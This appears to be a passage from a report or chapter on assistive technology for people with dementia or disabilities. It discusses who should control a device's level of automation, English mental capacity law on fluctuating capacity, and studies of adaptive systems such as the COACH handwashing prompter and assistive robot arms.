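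Twelve of the 20 operators took over from the autonomous mode, nine of them during the inspection. Some didn't understand what the robot was doing or feared a collision. Others took over because it was stuck, had stopped in a slightly wrong position or was following a mistaken instruction. Six returned to the autonomous mode once they had dealt with the problem, and the other six kept alternating. These operators wanted to take over briefly without giving up the automation, and a single click let them. The carers in Hwang and colleagues' study, by contrast, would have had to specify most of the help beforehand.

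However, the participants weren't carers. Their average age was 29, nearly all had links to the university, and 14 had a technical background. A small humanoid robot stood in for the older resident and answered from a script, so nobody could object to the visit or close the bedroom door. Designers can therefore learn something from the study about how an operator wants to steer, but nothing about what a resident would let the operator do. A household would have to decide separately which rooms the robot may enter and whether somebody has to answer first.

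### Where safety divides them

Every group in the nursing home agreed that the robot should accept a resident's refusal to go to therapy. Everyone except the residents wanted it to encourage the resident first, and therapists said they usually try at least twice themselves. Caregivers and therapists also wanted to be told about a refusal so that they could step in. A resident who refuses the robot may therefore have to refuse again to a member of staff.

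The agreement did not extend to the walk back. One caregiver argued that some residents can't judge the danger and staff may be unable to find them afterwards, so "in this case, safety comes first". Staff can accept one decision and override the other without being inconsistent, because a missed therapy session can usually be made up the next week, while a fall in the corridor can't be undone and staff will have to answer for it.

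Residents may have spoken less freely because a member of the care staff was present at their group discussion. Participants mentioned autonomy less often than safety overall, but Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that this is partly because autonomy came up mainly when residents refused therapy, while safety mattered throughout. Counting mentions is therefore a poor way to decide which should take priority.

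The German interviews show a similar division over the GPS bracelet. Some carers would limit a relative's privacy to keep them safe, while some people with dementia would rather keep their privacy even if it made them less safe. Among the carers, some thought it irresponsible to let a person with dementia go out alone even with a bracelet, while others pointed out that being able to check someone's location at any time could leave the carer permanently on alert.

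Views on who should control monitoring can also depend on professional role. Zhong and Schmiedel summarise a study by Kim and others, who asked caregivers and medical staff about an older person who wanted a bathroom fall-detection camera to stop filming. The medical staff favoured respecting the request immediately, while the caregivers saw the observation as part of their duty. The researchers then designed a system that analyses the positions of a person's joints and doesn't store camera footage. This reduces the privacy a person gives up to be monitored, but doesn't settle whether they may refuse monitoring altogether.

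Residents and caregivers in the nursing home also disagreed about privacy. Residents wanted their conversations with the robot to stay confidential. Caregivers generally agreed, but made an exception for information about a resident's physical or psychological condition. That exception could cover things a resident might want kept private, such as telling the robot that she feels low.

### Giving different people different permissions

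If one account controls everything, a daughter who needs to know about a fire risk can also shut off the stove and see whenever her parent cooks late. Separate permissions could give her only the alert. The table illustrates one possible arrangement for a stove monitor, based on what these groups asked for. None of the studies tested it.

| Permission | Who could hold it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel a shut-off at the stove | Resident | She can see what is in the pan |
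| Choose the wording, voice and number of reminders | Resident, with her daughter's help | The daughter may know what works, but the resident has to listen to it |
| Change the delay before a shut-off | Resident and daughter together | This is where independence and safety conflict most |
| Receive an alert if nobody responds | Daughter, or a neighbour who lives closer | Carers want to know about danger immediately |
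| Read the log of ordinary cooking | Resident, unless she shares it | A record can lead to reproaches |
| Add or remove people | Resident and one person she names | The installer should not keep control by accident |

The arrangement lets the family agree on part of the problem without settling all of it. Mother and daughter might both want an alert for a burner that has been on for an hour in an empty kitchen, even if they disagree about an automatic shut-off. It also makes some disagreements easier to see, because if both of them must approve a change to the delay, the daughter can't quietly shorten it from her phone.

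Under joint control, whoever prefers the current delay can block any change. If the starting delay is too short for the resident's cooking, her daughter can keep it that way by not agreeing to a longer one. The family might instead let either of them change the delay temporarily but require both to agree to a permanent change. Neither rule establishes who has legal authority to decide when the resident can't.

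Setting permissions also takes effort, which worried the carers in Hwang and colleagues' study. Six permissions for three people make 18 entries for just one appliance. Sensible defaults would spare most families from filling in the whole table, but somebody would still have to show the defaults to the resident and ask whether she agrees. Otherwise, the person who installs the monitor will probably accept them on her behalf.

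In the nursing home, the reminder, the knock at the door, the walk and the report to staff could each have its own permission. A resident could accept reminders, require the robot to ask before entering, and walk back alone as long as staff know when she sets out. That might satisfy a caregiver whose main fear is not being able to find her. Staff would have to ask the resident whether she would still feel that she was walking back alone.

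## Who should choose the level when the user's capacity fluctuates?

Separate permissions work only while the resident can use hers. *Decision-making capacity* is a person's ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, as judged by a legal or clinical test. When the resident's capacity fluctuates within a day, the household also needs a rule for whose choice counts at a given moment.

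A woman with Lewy body dementia who lives alone might set her stove monitor to "ask before switching off" on a morning when she is thinking clearly. That evening she puts soup on, goes to sit in the next room and becomes confused. The monitor asks whether to switch the stove off, and she says no.

### How capacity changes within a day

In Lewy body dementia, attention and alertness can change sharply over hours or even minutes. Someone who discusses the news at breakfast may be drowsy and muddled by evening, or see people who aren't there. An infection, an operation or a new drug can cause delirium, a state of confusion that usually develops over hours or days and is often worse at night. Some people with Parkinson's disease think more slowly as a dose of medication wears off. Fatigue after a brain injury can make a choice that was easy in the morning very hard by evening.

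Fatigue and medication cycles roughly follow a timetable, so a household can plan important decisions for the user's good hours, but delirium and the fluctuations of Lewy body dementia don't follow one. A monitor that switched to stricter rules at six every evening would restrict a user with either condition on evenings when she is thinking clearly, and give her no extra protection on a bad afternoon.

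An assessment on the day of installation therefore shows at most that she could choose a setting that day. Choosing a setting requires her to imagine future evenings, including some when she is unwell, while answering the prompt requires her to understand that a burner is on now, that nobody is watching it and that the pan could catch fire. She might be able to do either one without the other.

For *Ethics, design, and implementation criteria of digital assistive technologies*, Köhler, Perry and colleagues (2024) discussed digital assistive devices with 13 people in Germany, two of whom had dementia. The group wanted users to be able to refuse a device's help, even if that made them somewhat less safe. They also asked, but did not answer, who would turn the device off if a person with dementia refused it. Köhler and colleagues add that capacity depends on the situation and that the fear and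 confusion of being disoriented may affect it.

### The legal test in England and Wales

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets the test for people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. It opens with five principles:

- Everyone must assume that a person has capacity unless somebody establishes that she lacks it.
- Nobody may treat her as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help her have failed.
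- An unwise decision is not enough to show that she can't decide.
- Anyone who acts or decides for a person without capacity must do so in her best interests.
- Before acting, they must consider whether something less restrictive would achieve the same purpose.

Under section 2, a person lacks capacity in relation to a matter if, "at the material time", she can't make the decision for herself because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which may be temporary. Section 2 also rules out inferring incapacity merely from someone's age, appearance or condition, so a diagnosis of Lewy body dementia isn't enough to establish it. A court decides whether someone lacks capacity on the balance of probabilities, meaning whether it is more likely than not.

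Under section 3, a person is unable to decide if they cannot do at least one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in making the decision, or communicate the decision by any means. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of choosing either way and of not choosing. Retaining the information only briefly can be enough.

If the woman could repeat that evening that the stove was on but couldn't connect this with any danger, she would fail the part of the capacity test that concerns using or weighing information. If she said that the soup needed another half hour and she would go and sit with it, she would probably pass, even if her daughter thought the decision foolish. Forgetting the conversation by eight o'clock would not show that she lacked capacity when she answered.

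The duty to help comes before any of this. A spoken question from a device on the wall may be the wrong way to ask somebody who is frightened, and the Act specifically mentions simple language and visual aids. The household could try a picture of the lit burner, or a call from her daughter. The form of an assessment can affect its result. In *Oldham Metropolitan Borough Council v KZ*, a 2024 case summarised by Mental Health Law Online, the original psychiatric evidence was that a deaf man lacked capacity in every area. A psychologist with expertise in assessing deaf people later found that he could decide about his home, his care and contact with his family, although this capacity fluctuated daily.

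*Fluctuating Capacity in Context* (Scott and Ruck Keene, 2021) describes three situations a professional may face at any moment. If the person lacks capacity, section 5 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows the professional to act if they reasonably believe that she lacks it and that the action is in her best interests. If she has capacity and agrees, the professional can rely on her consent. If she has capacity and refuses, they normally can't go ahead. The professional can therefore err by respecting a refusal that she was unable to make, after which she comes to serious harm, or by overriding one that she was able to make.

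Scott and Ruck Keene wrote mainly about interventions such as medical treatment, where overriding a capable refusal violates the person's body. Cutting the power to a stove interferes with her home and private life, which is less drastic but still needs justification. Section 5 protects people who act on a reasonable belief, which a stove monitor can't hold. Whoever set it to ignore refusals would presumably have to explain why that was reasonable on the evenings when it ignored them.

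### A decision that comes back every evening

The test is easier to apply to a decision about a single operation than to decisions about a stove that someone uses daily. According to Landmark Chambers' *Fluctuating capacity the longitudinal approach and practical dilemmas*, the Law Commission pointed out in 2017 that the Act doesn't expressly deal with fluctuating capacity. The official Code of Practice advises choosing the time of day when a person is most alert, but it doesn't explain how to assess their ability to keep making the same kind of decision.

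Judges have dealt with fluctuating capacity in two main ways. One is the *anticipatory declaration*, in which the court decides in advance what will apply if the person loses capacity. In a case about a man known as DN, the court declared that he could make his own decisions about care except during a "meltdown", a state of heightened arousal and anxiety with triggers described in his care plan. While staff reasonably believed he was in that state, they could follow the plan without his consent.

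In the case of PWK, whose anxiety had many triggers, Sir Mark Hedley instead took a "longitudinal view". He looked at PWK's condition over time and made incapacity the starting point, while accepting that PWK might well have capacity when relaxed. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Fluctuating capacity* quotes his view that the closer a person is to capacity when a decision is made, the more weight the person's views must carry. He also held that the decision "must not be beyond change", because the person may regain capacity.

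Mrs Justice Lieven chose the longitudinal view for a woman known as PG. She thought care workers would find an anticipatory order almost impossible to operate, because different workers might judge PG's capacity differently, depending partly on how much of an episode each had seen. Landmark Chambers accepts the practical benefit of the longitudinal view but argues that it conflicts with the Act, because it reverses the presumption of capacity and lets carers decide for someone at moments when an assessment would have found her able to decide.

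That objection is especially strong for the stove. A longitudinal view would treat the woman as unable to choose her setting even on clear mornings, when she demonstrably can. An anticipatory rule fits better, but only if someone can recognise the bad periods. In *Leicestershire County Council v P* (2024), reported by Mental Health Law Online, the Court of Protection confirmed that it can make anticipatory declarations but made none for a woman whose capacity changed with episodes of dissociation. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the evidence did not make clear how carers could recognise those episodes, how often they occurred or how long they lasted. All the parties agreed, however, that she needed a crisis plan.

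### What changed in 2026

The functional test is the same in 2026, but the related law on confinement has changed. Since 2014, courts had treated people as deprived of their liberty if they lacked capacity to decide about their living arrangements, were under continuous supervision and control, and were not free to leave. The UK Supreme Court overruled that approach on 2 June 2026 in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*. Courts must now consider the person's whole situation. Someone without legal capacity may also give or withhold "valid consent" to confinement if she is aware enough of her living arrangements to know and communicate whether she is happy with them.

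This may not carry over to devices, so a resident who seems content with her monitor has not necessarily agreed to whatever it does. The regulator, the Care Quality Commission, rejects the equivalent step for care. Its *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* (2026) explains that "valid consent" doesn't apply to deciding whether someone consents to care and treatment, and that the Act's requirements are unchanged. Even for confinement, contentment may not be enough. Solicitors Journal's *Re BM (Deprivation of Liberty)* (2026) reports a case in which the judge would not have found valid consent from a 16-year-old who trusted his carers but did not appreciate the restrictions themselves.

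A stove shut-off alone is far from confinement, but a smart home that also locks the front door at night is much closer, and its installer would need to follow the new case law. The Justice Gap's *Supreme Court ruling ‘sets us back decades and removes safeguards’* (2026) reports that Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society fear fewer people will now get independent reviews and advocates. The government has announced no plans to legislate in response, and according to Mondaq's *The Government’s AGNI Response* (2026) it intends to publish further guidance in the autumn. Families and care workers who consult the main Code of Practice are reading advice that has not been updated since 2007 and that Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated* describes as significantly out of date.

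### A different starting point in the UN convention

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the United Kingdom has ratified, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. Legal capacity means the standing to hold rights and make decisions that count in law, whatever a person's mental abilities. States must give people the support they need to use it. Safeguards must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences", guard against conflicts of interest, and ensure that any measure is as short as possible and regularly reviewed.

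The UN committee that monitors the convention reads Article 12 as requiring states to replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making. If nobody can establish what a person wants after real efforts, the committee says others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than on their view of her best interests. The 2005 Act also puts support first, but it lets someone else decide once support has failed, which conflicts with the committee's reading.

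The committee's approach would mean asking what the woman with the soup is trying to achieve and what help she needs to achieve it. That is a better question than whether she passes a test, but it doesn't always have one answer. Her settled will may be to keep living at home and cooking for herself, which a fire would end, while her preference at that moment is for the monitor to leave her alone. Article 12 protects both her will and her preference but has no rule for which prevails when they conflict.

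### Her present choice always governs

The best argument for letting the user's present choice set the level is that nobody has to judge her state of mind, so nobody can misuse that judgement. People rarely question someone's capacity when she agrees with them. In an early ruling about CDM, a woman with diabetes and fluctuating capacity, the judge held that she had capacity when she made appropriate decisions about treatment and lacked it when her decisions were "manifestly inappropriate". That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the principle that people may make unwise decisions, and a worried son could easily apply it when deciding whether his mother may use the stove.

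She also has to live through the evening, and turning off the heat on her dinner despite her protests may frighten her, even if it would have seemed sensible to her that morning.

But following every "no" means treating each one as a choice. She may have been refusing the shut-off, asking for the noise to stop, or answering a visitor only she could see. If she didn't know the stove was on, she made no decision that leaving the burner on would respect.

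### An earlier choice governs while she can't decide

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended the authority of earlier choices under the name *precedent autonomy*. He argued that people care about how each moment feels but also have convictions about how their lives should go, such as not becoming a danger to others or not being kept alive in a condition they would find degrading. On this view, someone who can no longer form or apply such convictions still has an interest in others following the ones she held earlier. Respecting her autonomy means respecting what she decided when she was able to.

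Rebecca Dresser objected that this can sacrifice the interests of the person who exists now to those of an earlier self with different concerns. A person with dementia may be content with a life she once dreaded, and her present comfort and distress matter whether or not her earlier self foresaw them. People who plan ahead also know little about what their future condition will be like.

Agnieszka Jaworska qualified this, arguing that many people with dementia can still value things even when they can no longer work out how to act on what they value. This distinction is particularly useful for assistive devices. If the woman says she must keep the soup warm for her husband, who died years ago, she is wrong about the facts but still cares about feeding people. Her daughter can turn the stove off and sit down with her to a bowl of soup, which respects the value without following the mistaken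 plan.

This dispute mainly concerns people who won't return to their earlier state. The woman with the soup probably will, perhaps by the next morning, and she can then say whether she is glad that the stove turned off. Dresser's objection is weaker here because the same person who made the rule will later face its consequences and can change it. Her distress during the evening still matters, so her earlier choice doesn't justify enforcing the rule roughly.

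Mental health services already use *self-binding directives* for illness that comes in episodes. In such a directive, a person who is well asks others to treat her, or admit her to hospital, during a future episode even if she refuses at the time. People with bipolar disorder are the usual example, since someone who is becoming manic may refuse the treatment she would ask for a month later. A good directive specifies the early signs of an episode, who should recognise them and what those people may do.

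In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes a valid advance decision to refuse medical treatment binding. A request for treatment or an instruction about a stove counts only as evidence of the person's wishes when others decide what is in her best interests. Scott and Ruck Keene still recommend helping people with fluctuating capacity to plan for the times when they can't decide.

Some dementia experts would extend such planning to technology. AboJabel, Welsch and Schicktanz (2024), in *Cross-cultural perspectives on intelligent assistive technology in dementia care*, interviewed 15 Israeli and 20 German experts, and some of the Israelis suggested asking people in advance whether they would accept devices such as GPS trackers. These were professionals' opinions, and nobody tested whether such directives worked. Köhler and colleagues also favour planning ahead, including deciding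 who may turn a device off when the user is afraid or confused. They note that such planning assumes people understand both the device and their own future situation. It would be hard for a new user to understand both.

### A trusted person decides under limits

No instruction can cover everything that might be on the stove. A daughter can call, ask what her mother is cooking, hear how she sounds and suggest turning the heat down. Her mother may agree even if she refused the monitor, and then nobody has to override her. The strongest reason to involve the daughter is that she can support her mother's decision before considering making it for her.

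Under English law, the woman can grant this authority while she has capacity by appointing her daughter as an attorney for health and welfare. The daughter may then decide such matters when her mother can't. An attorney must act in the person's best interests, considering her past and present wishes and whether she is likely to regain capacity. Neither the appointment nor installing the monitor's app gives the daughter the right to overrule a mother who is thinking clearly.

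Families differ over how much risk to accept, so the limits need to be specific. The woman might authorise her daughter to have one burner switched off on one evening, but not to disable the stove for a month or change the setting permanently. She might also name a neighbour as a second contact in case her daughter doesn't answer the phone. A brief call also provides little evidence for judging capacity, whereas the care workers in PG's case would at least have been in the same room.

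### Authority depends on the type of action

Most of a stove monitor's actions need no judgement about anyone's capacity. A reminder can hardly do harm, and a burner that the monitor turns off can be turned back on. Disabling the stove for weeks or locking a door is much more serious. A household could let the monitor take small, reversible actions under standing rules the woman has approved, send doubtful cases to her daughter, and reserve anything lasting for a proper discussion or formal decision. Participants in Köhler and colleagues' study made a similar distinction when they pointed out that door locks can amount to a deprivation of liberty and need a judge's decision in Germany.

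This arrangement requires difficult judgements only for the few actions that warrant them, but small actions can add up. If the monitor turns off the stove every evening while she is making dinner, each shut-off is minor and reversible, but in effect she can no longer cook dinner. The household should therefore also limit how often the monitor can intervene before somebody talks to her about it.

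### The soup, under each rule

The monitor asked, as she had instructed, and she said no. The table shows what each rule would do next.

| Rule | What happens to the stove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Her present choice governs | Stays on | She may not know that it is on |
| Her morning choice governs, as she stated it | Stays on | She never said what a confused refusal should mean |
| Her morning choice governs, with a self-binding instruction | Goes off if she is confused | Somebody has to establish that she is confused |
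| Her daughter decides under limits | Depends on what the daughter learns by phone | The daughter may not answer, or may be too cautious |
| Authority depends on the action | Goes off after a short delay, and she can turn it on again | It may override a refusal that she was able to make |

In the second row, "ask before switching off" produces the same result as giving her present choice full authority, though anyone who supports precedent autonomy might expect the morning choice to protect her in the evening. The setting treats a confused no the same as a considered one. She may have chosen "ask" because she wanted the final word in all circumstances, or because she assumed she would be able to answer sensibly. The daughter can't tell which from the setting, so it would help to have recorded the reason for the choice as well.

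A self-binding instruction removes that ambiguity, but both it and the daughter's decision depend on a judgement about her mother's state. Suppose the mother refuses 20 prompts in a month, 15 while clear and 5 while confused, and the person judging her state is right four times out of five in both conditions. That person would override 4 of the confused refusals and 3 of the clear ones, and respect 1 confused refusal that left the burner on. Three of the seven shut-offs would override a decision she was able to make, even though the judge is fairly accurate, because she is thinking clearly when she makes most of her refusals. Whether sensors could judge her state more accurately is a question for adaptive systems.

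Changing what a refusal does could reduce the number of judgements. The danger comes from a lit burner in an empty kitchen, so a "no" from the armchair could keep the burner on for ten more minutes, and going back to the kitchen could stop the countdown. If she is clear-headed and wants the soup, she can go and stand by it. If she is confused and stays in the armchair, the burner goes off without anyone declaring her incapable. If she goes to the kitchen confused, she is at least beside the pan, although the monitor would have to start again when she left.

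This rule would be unfair to someone who can't easily walk to the kitchen, and she would need another way to show that someone was attending to the pan. It also overrides a clear-headed woman who would rather risk her soup than get up. The household should agree the rule with her on a clear day, and she should be able to withdraw from it on another clear day. Smoking oil would need a much shorter delay.

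### Would the usual safeguards help her?

It is hard to choose how long a time-limited override should last. If the monitor locks the stove for 12 hours at eight in the evening, the user can't make porridge at seven the next morning, however clear-headed she is. With a two-hour lock, she can use the stove again at ten, when she may be more confused than before. It is better to limit the override to one event, so that the monitor turns the burner off, she can turn it on again by hand, and the monitor then resumes watching it as usual. If she keeps turning it back on during a bad night, someone needs to visit or ring, since repeated shut-offs won't calm her down.

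By morning she may not remember any of this, so a short note for her could record that the soup was on at 7.40, the kitchen was empty, the monitor asked, she said no, and the stove went off at 7.50. It should leave out verdicts such as "confused", which the monitor can't establish and relatives could later use against her. She should see the note before anyone else does, though some people will want company when they read it. If her daughter or a care worker made the decision, the note should also include their reason. Scott and Ruck Keene advise professionals to be ready to explain why they accepted that someone had capacity to refuse a necessary intervention, and a person whose refusal they overrode deserves an explanation at least as much.

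**Return to her own setting.** If the woman's daughter tightens the setting for the night, the change should lapse the next morning unless the daughter has a reason to renew it. Requiring the woman to prove that she has recovered would reverse the presumption of capacity. During a delirium that lasts several days, this rule would return control too early unless the daughter renewed the change each day. That is a reasonable burden, because several such days in a row are also a reason to call a doctor.

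After the lapse, the household has a good opportunity to ask the question that the original setup left out. With the note in front of her, the woman can say whether she would have wanted the soup switched off. She is now planning from a real evening, with a device she has seen working, which partly answers the worry about planning for an unfamiliar future. If she says she was enjoying the quiet and knew exactly what was on the stove, the family could lengthen the delay. If the note alarms her, she can add the missing instruction in her own words and choose who should ring her next time.

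## Should the system change its own level?

The woman with the soup could revise her stove monitor's delay with her family the next morning. An adaptive monitor would shorten the delay by itself that evening, because its sensor readings suggested she was confused. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) divide the design of adaptive systems into the ways a system can change its behaviour and the triggers for those changes. The triggers are the harder part in assistive systems, because no sensor measures confusion, fatigue or need directly.

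### How COACH estimates what a user needs

COACH, the handwashing system that Hwang and colleagues showed to family carers on video, is a well-documented example. Hoey, Poupart and colleagues (2009), in *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video*, describe a version with a camera above the washbasin, a screen and loudspeakers. Its software keeps a *belief state*, a set of probabilities for everything it can't observe with certainty. Some concern the task, such as whether the tap is on and whether the hands are soapy. Three others concern the user:

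- her level of dementia, which the model treats as constant during the trial
- her responsiveness, meaning which kind of prompt she acts on, if any, which can differ from one handwash to the next
- her awareness of what she is doing, which can change within a handwash

COACH infers these from her hand movements. Suppose it estimates a 60% probability that she is aware, and she then stops moving for a long time. If aware users pause like this 10% of the time and unaware users 40% of the time (invented figures), that probability falls to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.16), or about 27%.

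The software then chooses between waiting, prompting and calling a caregiver. A prompt can be a short spoken instruction, a more detailed one, or a detailed one with a video. The planning method is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, which picks the action with the best expected total of rewards and penalties over time when the true situation is hidden. Finishing the handwash earns a large reward. Every prompt carries a penalty, which is larger for detailed prompts because they may make the user feel less independent. Prompts and calls to the caregiver also carry larger penalties if she is aware. So when COACH is unsure, waiting to see what she does is often best.

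Hoey and colleagues set these rewards and costs by hand and acknowledge that designers should work them out with carers and users. Until someone does, how readily COACH steps in depends partly on the researchers' guess about how much a prompt bothers people.

In one handwash from the trial, a woman rinsed her hands and began to dry them without using soap. After 31 seconds COACH gave the short prompt to use the soap. She didn't respond, so it played the video version. After about 70 seconds it called the caregiver, who pointed to the soap, and the woman then used it.

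Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues (2008), in *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*, report that the same woman often answered the soap prompt with "No thank you, I don't want to". COACH had no microphone, and its model had no value for "understood and refused", so it treated a refusal as a failure to respond and gave more help. There may be good reasons to insist on soap in a care home, but here the insistence came from a gap in the model.

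### What the trial found

Six people aged 73 to 92 took part at a long-term care facility in Toronto. Five had moderate dementia and one had severe dementia, and their substitute decision makers gave consent. Each was scheduled to wash their hands once every weekday for eight weeks, alternating two weeks without COACH and two weeks with it. The table shows the averages per handwash.

| Participant | Steps done without the caregiver (of 5): no COACH | With COACH | Caregiver interactions: no COACH | With COACH |
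|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (severe) | 0.38 | 1.33 | 15.19 | 15.56 |
| S3 | 4.95 | 5.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| S4 | 4.10 | 5.00 | 1.95 | 0.00 |
| S5 | 3.60 | 4.53 | 4.10 | 1.33 |
| S6 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| S8 | 4.57 | 5.00 | 2.05 | 1.94 |

Mihailidis and colleagues report that the five people with moderate dementia completed 11% more steps independently and had 60% or 66% fewer interactions with the caregiver (the paper gives both figures). Nearly all of that reduction came from S4 and S5. S3 and S6 hardly needed help to begin with, and S8, the woman who refused the soap, needed about as much help as before. Her perfect score for independent steps is hard to reconcile with the report that she used soap only when a person told her to. Steps that COACH prompted also counted as independent, so the score measures independence from the caregiver.

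It is less clear that the adaptive prompting produced the gain. The moderate group completed about 0.46 more steps per handwash with COACH, or roughly 46 steps in all if the planned handwashes took place. Only 25 of their steps followed a correct prompt, so prompts explain about half the gain at most. Some of the rest may have come from a delay that a much simpler device could also provide. Mihailidis and colleagues suggest that COACH helped by waiting longer than most caregivers would, because people sometimes resumed the task by themselves after a few seconds.

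In simulation, the planner scored 4.8, not significantly higher than the 4.6 for a simple set of confidence thresholds. For the least impaired, fully aware simulated users, doing nothing scored 9.7 and the planner scored 8.3. The trial compared COACH with a caregiver, so we can't tell from it whether COACH was better than a fixed sequence of prompts. Other evidence is scarce. *Use of the physical environment to support everyday activities*, a systematic review on dementia, found only three articles on handwashing, including this trial.

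COACH missed about 11% of the users' errors, but its unnecessary prompts caused more trouble. Of its 299 prompts, 152 came when the person had done nothing wrong. Most of these told people to use the soap, often while they were drying their hands after finishing. The designers had made the belief state drift slowly back towards "hands not washed" so that COACH could recover if it wrongly registered someone as finished. This drift triggered the soap prompt for people who dried their hands slowly. One participant would ask what she had done, then tell COACH to shut up. S5 complied with prompts most often, and when he followed a wrong one he went back to an earlier step and became confused, so the caregiver had to help him more.

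### A formula for matching help to need

Socially assistive robots, which help mainly by talking and gesturing, raise the same problem. Wilson and Tickle-Degnen (2018), in *Towards a Computational Model of Dignity to Guide Autonomous Assistive Robots*, propose a simple measure of how well a robot preserves a person's autonomy:

autonomy = (*c* − |need − assistance|) ÷ *c*

Need and assistance are on the same scale, and *c* is the largest possible gap between them. In the paper's example, a robot helps someone sort pills, using levels of assistance from an occupational therapy manual that run from 1 (verbal support) to 9 (complete assistance). After the first misplaced pill, the robot might estimate a need of 2 and say that there seems to be a mistake. If the person hesitates and looks at the robot, the estimate rises to 3, and the robot suggests moving the blue pill.

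With nine levels, *c* is 8. If the need is 3 and the robot gives level 3, autonomy is 8 ÷ 8 = 1. If it gives level 1 or level 5, autonomy is (8 − 2) ÷ 8 = 0.75. But these two mistakes have different consequences. At level 1, the robot says something like "Keep going" to a person who may then take the wrong medicine. At level 5, the pills end up in the right place, but the person may feel that the robot has taken over.

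A designer could give different weights to providing too little help and providing too much. Suppose the need is equally likely to be 2 or 4. The original formula rates levels 2, 3 and 4 as equally good on average. Level 4 becomes the best choice if too little help is three times as bad as too much, and level 2 becomes the best if the reverse is true. The weights therefore determine what the system does when it is unsure, and the person receiving the help has a strong claim to choose them.

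The formula also assumes that the robot's estimate of need is correct. If the robot estimates a need of 5 and gives level 5, the score is 1, even if the real need was 2 and the true score is 0.625. The formula also leaves out what the person wants. Someone may need level 3 to finish quickly but prefer to work it out alone. At the top of the scale, a person who needs complete assistance and gets it also scores 1, without having made any decisions. The score is useful as a measure of how well help fits an estimate, but "autonomy" is a misleading name for it.

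*Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots* (Wilson, 2022) partly addresses this. Wilson's newer design estimates need on five levels from speech and gaze. For example, looking back and forth between the task and the robot counts as seeking confirmation. The robot also treats the user's stated preferences as constraints when it plans its help. Wilson acknowledges that too much help can make people feel controlled, that too little can leave them stuck, and that the field still lacks measures of a robot's effect on its user's autonomy. He also describes a project in which designers, some of them visually impaired, planned a robot to guide blind people through buildings. They rejected the idea that it should approach anyone who seemed to need guidance, because they wanted people to decide whether and when to get help.

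### Reading difficulty from a joystick

A robot arm can gather evidence from its user's commands. In *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) looked for signals an arm could use to detect when its user was struggling. Their 20 participants were 8 people with spinal cord injuries (average age 45) and 12 uninjured people (average age 27). They used a joystick, a sip-and-puff switch and a set of head switches for tasks such as scooping cereal and stacking cups, then rated the difficulty.

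The table shows how closely each signal followed the ratings. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Signal | Injured group | Uninjured group |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of commands | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Number of mode switches | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Smoothness of commands | −0.37 | −0.48 |
| Smoothness of the arm's path | −0.47 | −0.65 |
| Time to finish | 0.29 | 0.55 |
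| Heart-rate variability | −0.14 (not significant) | 0.10 (not significant) |

People who found a task hard tended to give more frequent, jerkier commands, and the arm's path was less smooth. But every usable signal was weaker in people with spinal cord injuries, the group the arm is for. The best one, path smoothness, accounts for only about 22% of the variation in their ratings, compared with 42% in the uninjured group. Nejati Javaremi and Argall conclude that designers should use data from people with spinal cord injuries to build adaptive control for them.

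The correlations also combine three quite different interfaces. If a sip-and-puff switch makes every task harder and every movement jerkier, that alone produces a correlation between difficulty and jerkiness, but it doesn't help the arm detect when somebody who uses the same switch every day has become tired. Participants gave their ratings after the task, so the study can't show whether the signals would have identified the difficult moments. The study was a pilot meant to find candidate signals, and it found some, but the arm didn't change its level in response to anything.

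Acting on a signal can also change it. If the robot takes more control, the arm's path becomes smoother because the robot is steering. A system that measured only the path would infer that the task had become easy and withdraw its help, and the path would become jerky again. COACH had a related problem. Some of its prompts started just as the user began the right step anyway, and Hoey and colleagues suspect that the system overestimated how much those prompts helped.

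### A feeding robot that has to find the plate

A robot may also need help from its user before it has learned enough to help on its own. *Investigating the Levels of Autonomy for Personalization in Assistive Robotics* (Karim, Nanavati and colleagues, 2023) examines a feeding robot that loses sight of the plate when its user sits at an angle to the table. The researchers interviewed one quadriplegic man, an assistive technology expert who had used the robot before, and showed him simulated videos of three solutions. The user could steer the arm until the camera was centred on the plate, steer it until part of the plate was visible and let the robot do the rest, or let the robot scan the table by itself.

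He preferred the second option and said he would use it "99% of the time". Steering the arm precisely would be hard for him, and a scanning arm would need clear space around him. But if the robot took more than 30 seconds to take over, he would rather find the plate himself. He suggested a button for telling the robot when to take control, but Karim and colleagues thought this might add delay and make the robot more dependent on its user.

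They also expect the robot to save his steering patterns and do more by itself as it learns, so that full autonomy might eventually become preferable. That is plausible for a man who always sits in one of three positions. But unless the robot asked him at some point, he would move from shared control to full autonomy without choosing it. One person's reaction to videos isn't enough to tell how people would feel about such a gradual change, and the robot didn't yet have the software to find the plate.

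### Adaptive and adaptable control in a simulated plant

Direct comparisons of adaptive and adaptable control come mostly from process control and similar work, where operators supervise highly automated equipment. In one experiment, 36 people trained for three hours on a simulated process control task and then worked for four hours, partly in loud noise. The level of automation changed in response to events in the process for one group and to changes in the operator's performance for another. The third group changed the level themselves.

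None of the three arrangements clearly improved performance. The people who set their own level managed the system more actively and felt more confident. The group whose performance triggered the changes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the others. This may be because people find it stressful to know that they will lose control if they do badly. If so, a robot arm that takes over when movements become jerky could be stressful for a person with a tremor, who would lose control most often on the days when the tremor was worst.

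A second experiment in the same simulator compared three ways of letting 60 people choose the level themselves. They could change it freely, could change it after a prompt, or had to choose when the system told them to. All three reduced the harmful effects of noise, partly because people chose more automation when it was noisy. Requiring a choice worked slightly better than the other two methods.

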